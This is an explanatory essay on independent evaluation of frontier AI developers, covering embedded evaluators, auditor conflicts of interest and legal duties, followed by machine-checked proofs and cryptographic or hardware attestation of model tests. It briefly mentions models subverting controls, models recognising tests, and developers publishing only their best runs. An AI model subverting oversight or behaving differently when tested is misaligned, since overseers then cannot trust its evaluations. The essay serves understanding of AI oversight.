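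OpenAI had already begun a small trial of this arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but could publish only a broad summary, and they could not tell readers what OpenAI had redacted from it.

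### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" as well.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies, and NPR noted that the press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

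Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as talks went on, and on 15 October it announced much better terms for METR and described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, though it can require redactions, while those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need its approval. A lack of alarming reports from the lowest tier is therefore weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic could have blocked them.

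In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

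Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a rule about sensitive information by helping an evaluator. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports further limits on Apollo's access. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic, as reported by the end of November.

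| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Evidence on four agreed claims about whether models subvert controls |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
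| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

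The other three have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and can choose its own priorities within that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

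Von Arx and Korbak both complained that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The critics are right about the promise, since assessors may speak only to approved staff, a restriction employees would not normally face. The programme still gives outsiders evidence from training that they could not get by testing a finished product.

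How much readers gain depends on what evaluators can publish. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a project separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reported. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

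METR was free to tell readers this, which it could not do after the summer trial at OpenAI. Readers therefore know that they are mostly trusting METR's judgement, much as John Hardwig trusted physicists about relativity. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but nobody outside can examine it to find out.

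### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A field experiment in India provides the best evidence on whether it matters who hires an auditor. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. They left a randomly chosen group of plants under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

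Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors failed was over the limit, they had passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A pass could therefore raise the odds that a plant was within the limit by at most about 14%, which made it almost worthless as evidence. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

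The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI company. But simple measurements should be harder to slant than complicated judgements, so the pressure on evaluators of AI may do more damage.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it as a consultant. They write that the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. One scandal can't show how common such failures are, and the Gujarat trial is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group.

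METR avoids Andersen's conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still depends on developers for access and free computing, and it has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship". It also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close friends or relatives among them.

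METR's refusal of payment resembles only one of the changes made in Gujarat, the change to fees. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who assesses them, and no second team routinely repeats the work. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that audits the auditors. Together these proposals would come fairly close to the Gujarat system.

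### What the law requires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty to accept outside evaluation would change this.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes some way towards requiring outside evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie say it requires independent assessment in certain situations, while NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's rules as a recommendation. The descriptions differ because the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it commits to outside evaluation of its riskiest models, with exceptions such as when it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission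 gained the power to enforce them a year later.

California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI companies' work, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. A registry can help the public identify auditors, but it doesn't by itself give those auditors access to developers.

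Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. It would bring in independent verification organisations nationally. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped with the bill's language, told CNBC that the government needs to oversee these bodies, or they might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. The bill had not become law when CNBC reported on it in October.

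The White House accord of 29 September requires less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI each promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator of its choice, but nobody can enforce the promise in court. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November programme. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay by early December, setting out five things that AI legislation should include.

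### Secrets, costs and too few people

Developers' most understandable objection is that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, binding agreements cover METR's embedded team, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's confidential information. Brundage and colleagues hope that auditors will carry good safety practices from one company to another, but this is harder for a team that can't share its work even with its own colleagues.

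Access also increases the risk of theft, because an evaluator with a copy of a model's weights is one more person thieves can hack or bribe. Escorts and company-owned laptops, as in the summer trial at OpenAI, reduce this risk. Software can also allow testing without the evaluator seeing the model or the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

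Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at higher levels. Even the smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. Leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and could easily afford audits, though smaller companies might struggle.

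Finding qualified people is much harder. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Freedman estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do such work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. This would make auditors more independent but temporarily shrink an already small supply of them.

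A small audit team may reassure the public more than it should. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience, while six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

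Suppose a company has 10,000 records of training and testing, and 20 of them reveal a serious problem. Auditors who read 200 at random have about a two in three chance of missing all 20. If they read 1,000, the chance is still 12%. They can do better by choosing which records to read, but for that they need either software to search the records or employees willing to point out the right ones.

Krell still prefers having the six evaluators to having none, and suggests treating their work as a pilot. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that the public often believes financial audits can guarantee the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want each AI audit to state its level and its assumptions, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A developer that changes its models every few weeks would then need repeated audits.

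## Proofs and records that a machine can check, 1976–2026

Auditors are scarce and need confidential access, so it would help if computers could do some of the checking. They already do this well in mathematics, where a demonstration is a proof that anyone who follows it must accept.

### Two proofs that nobody could check by hand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and argued that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five, which is a contradiction.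 The work took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem by hand, and the written part was nearly as hard to check. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify the proof, soon gave up, and found a simpler one, which also needed a computer.

Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to referee. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. In 2003 their chairman reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not finish checking it because they had run out of energy. The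 journal published it in 2005.

Few papers can have been refereed more carefully, but Hales wanted more than the referees' 99% certainty. He started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, one in which a computer program can check every step. He and 21 collaborators finished it in August 2014. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

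### How a proof checker works

Suppose a program contains only two rules for adding whole numbers. S(n) means the number after n, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1).

- Rule 1: a + 0 = a
- Rule 2: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs as follows:

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by rule 2
3. S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)), by the definition of 1
4. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by rule 2
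5. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by rule 1
6. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4

The program compares each line with the rule it cites. If a line read 2 + S(0) = 2, it would fit neither rule, and the program would reject the proof. The program checks a long proof the same way, using more rules and a library of theorems it has already checked.

A user still has to trust the checker's core, the part that applies the rules. Every proof passes through the core, so its designers keep it small. The core of HOL Light, the main checker in Flyspeck, has a few hundred lines of code. Other people can read it or write a second checker to compare with it.

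The user must also check that the formal statement means what she thinks it does. In Lean, a popular language for formal proofs, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 by default, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean would therefore accept a theorem that subtracting whole numbers never gives a negative answer. The proof would be valid, but it would mislead a reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense.

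### Do proofs need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, discuss it, teach it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, not because a written proof exists. This process also exposes errors. They opposed plans to prove computer programs correct because they thought such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read, and so would never go through this process. Even if an automatic verifier approved a program, they wrote, the programmer would not know how dependable or safe it was.

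Defenders of formal proof reply that people can examine the checker instead of every proof. Its small core does go through a social process, since many people read it, use it and try to break it. The Kepler referees also ran out of energy, which is not a risk with a machine checker.

Tests of verified software support this reply. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah ran huge numbers of random programs through C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof for most of its stages, they found errors only in the parts without a proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating several computers, all arising from the assumptions, specifications and tools around the proofs. So De Millo and his colleagues were too pessimistic about the proofs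 but right that approval from a verifier does not make a program dependable.

Paulson created Isabelle, one of the proof checkers used in Flyspeck. In his essay on the Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it", he argues that nobody can do without trust, and that no number of experiments could prove a scientific model perfectly accurate. The essay doesn't mention proof checkers, but formal proof comes closer to the motto than most modern research does, because anyone with a good enough computer can rerun the check. It still requires some trust in the computer, the checker's core and the people who wrote the definitions.

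### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from a model it had not made public. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said it was providing formal proofs in Lean for "many" of them, but published figures put the share below half. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) both give 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third, perhaps because it counts differently.

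OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing a batch of 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. An error can spread easily in such a batch because the manuscripts build on one another. One manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether equations have solutions in fractions, depended on two other new results that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed.

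Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts were known to be faulty, but people had barely started reading the collection, so the actual number could be higher. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

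One of the best-supported results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all of the function's non-trivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the manuscript's claim. Outsiders also reran the check. Human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed a second manuscript, with the weaker bound of 11/12, was correct (kwnorton, 2026, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*).

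### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the expression itself is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, but the original argument was still wrong.

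They found a similar mismatch in the solution OpenAI had announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper states one bound using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or borrow its intermediate results, because the computer has not checked those results.

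On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, avoided this problem by releasing a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with only a four-page note. A day later the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that several independent programs accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes, and that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed the hypothesis.

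Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says Alpöge's proof could be invalid only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. A valid proof could still be of the wrong statement, so people separately confirmed that this one proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Under the hypothesis, every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2, so the proof also confirms OpenAI's earlier claim that none has real part above 7/8, though it doesn't confirm OpenAI's argument.

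Experts therefore accepted the result before anyone had fully understood the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. De Millo and his colleagues did not expect mathematicians to believe a proof before fully understanding it. But they were right that mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the result is true, and specialists will spend months trying to learn how this one works.

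Formalising a proof can also reveal errors that referees missed. In November, Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. The company reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

None of this helps readers with a proof they cannot see. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the mathematicians' advisory group recommends against giving chosen people early access, partly because the company gains credibility from those people's reputations. Boyle gained credibility in the same way when he named his witnesses.

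### Proving which model took a test

Lean can verify a theorem but not a company's account of how its model found the proof. OpenAI said that nearly all the papers came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model. Safety tests have the same weakness, because outsiders can't confirm that the model a company sells is the one it tested.

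Cryptography offers a partial solution that keeps the model secret. It starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A model's weights are a file too. A developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why:

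1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. It can't later substitute another model without changing the hash.
2. An outside tester chooses the questions and the scoring rule. The developer has already fixed the weights, so it can't train the model on these questions.
3. The developer runs the model and records the calculation as a long list of equations, which all hold only if the weights behind the hash produced these answers and this score.
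4. The developer's software condenses the record into a short proof that the equations hold.
5. The tester's software checks the proof against the hash, the questions and the score, without access to the weights.

It may seem odd that a short check can cover billions of calculations. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, and tests whether

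A(Br) = Cr

If the claimed product C is wrong, a test with one random column detects the error at least half the time, so twenty random columns will all miss it at most about once in a million attempts. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one test takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge proofs use related spot checks on numbers that stay hidden.

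Making such a proof takes far more computation than checking it. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch software took 150 seconds on one processor core to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. At that rate, proving a test with 300 answers of 500 tokens would take about 260 days of processor time, and proving a million tokens of an agent's output would take almost five years. Many processors can share the work, but the best models are probably far larger. The software also has to round the weights, so the model in the proof may behave slightly differently from the one on sale.

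Secure hardware is much faster. The processor runs the test in protected memory, calculates hashes of the program and the weights, and signs them together with the score, using a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Anyone can check the signature. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chip processed only 4 to 8% less text in its protected mode. They also found that, on ordinary processors, protection reduced the throughput of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights by less than 10%. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge used secure hardware to run typical audit tests on Llama 3.1.

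A signature from secure hardware can't be trusted if someone has stolen the signing key. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems by tapping the connection between processor and memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI developer running tests in its own data centre would have. An outsider would therefore need some control over the hardware before relying on its signature.

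Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only which computation ran. It would still be valid if the questions were useless, if the model recognised the test, or if the developer tested twenty versions of the model and published only the best score. A log of every run would help, especially if each entry contained a hash of the one before, since nobody could then delete or alter an entry without changing all the later ones. But a run that nobody entered would leave no gap, much like a failed trial that never reached Boyle's notebook. To know that they were using the system the developer had tested, buyers would also need the answers they receive to carry a signature covering both the weights and the safeguards.

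### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want proof that an AI system is safe, not only proof of which test it took. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of failure is below some limit. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on this approach.

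A tank with a heater is a simple example. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and never rises when it is off. The specification is that the tank must stay below 90 degrees. Suppose the tank starts below 88 degrees, and a controller checks it every minute and keeps the heater off until the next check whenever the temperature is 88 or more. If the temperature is below 88 at a check, it can't reach 90 before the next one. If it is 88 or more, it stops rising, so the tank always stays below 90. An AI system of any complexity could run the heater the rest of the time, as long as it could not override this rule.

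Even with a sound proof, the tank will overheat if the thermometer reads three degrees low or a machine next to it gives off heat. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson made the general objection that nobody has models of human bodies or societies accurate enough to support proofs about harm. Writing the specification is just as difficult. An AI system that helps biologists would need a rule separating dangerous advice from useful advice, and experts can't yet write one that covers every case.

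Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that these parts are hard to build. They suggest allowing for uncertainty in the world model and using AI to help write it. The approach seems more practical for narrow tasks, such as controlling machinery, than for a general assistant.

The formal proofs of autumn 2026 greatly weaken the older objection that such proofs would take too much work to write. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. But Fermat's Last Theorem has a short, exact statement that mathematicians already agreed on, and nobody has a comparable statement of what it would mean for a general AI system to be safe.
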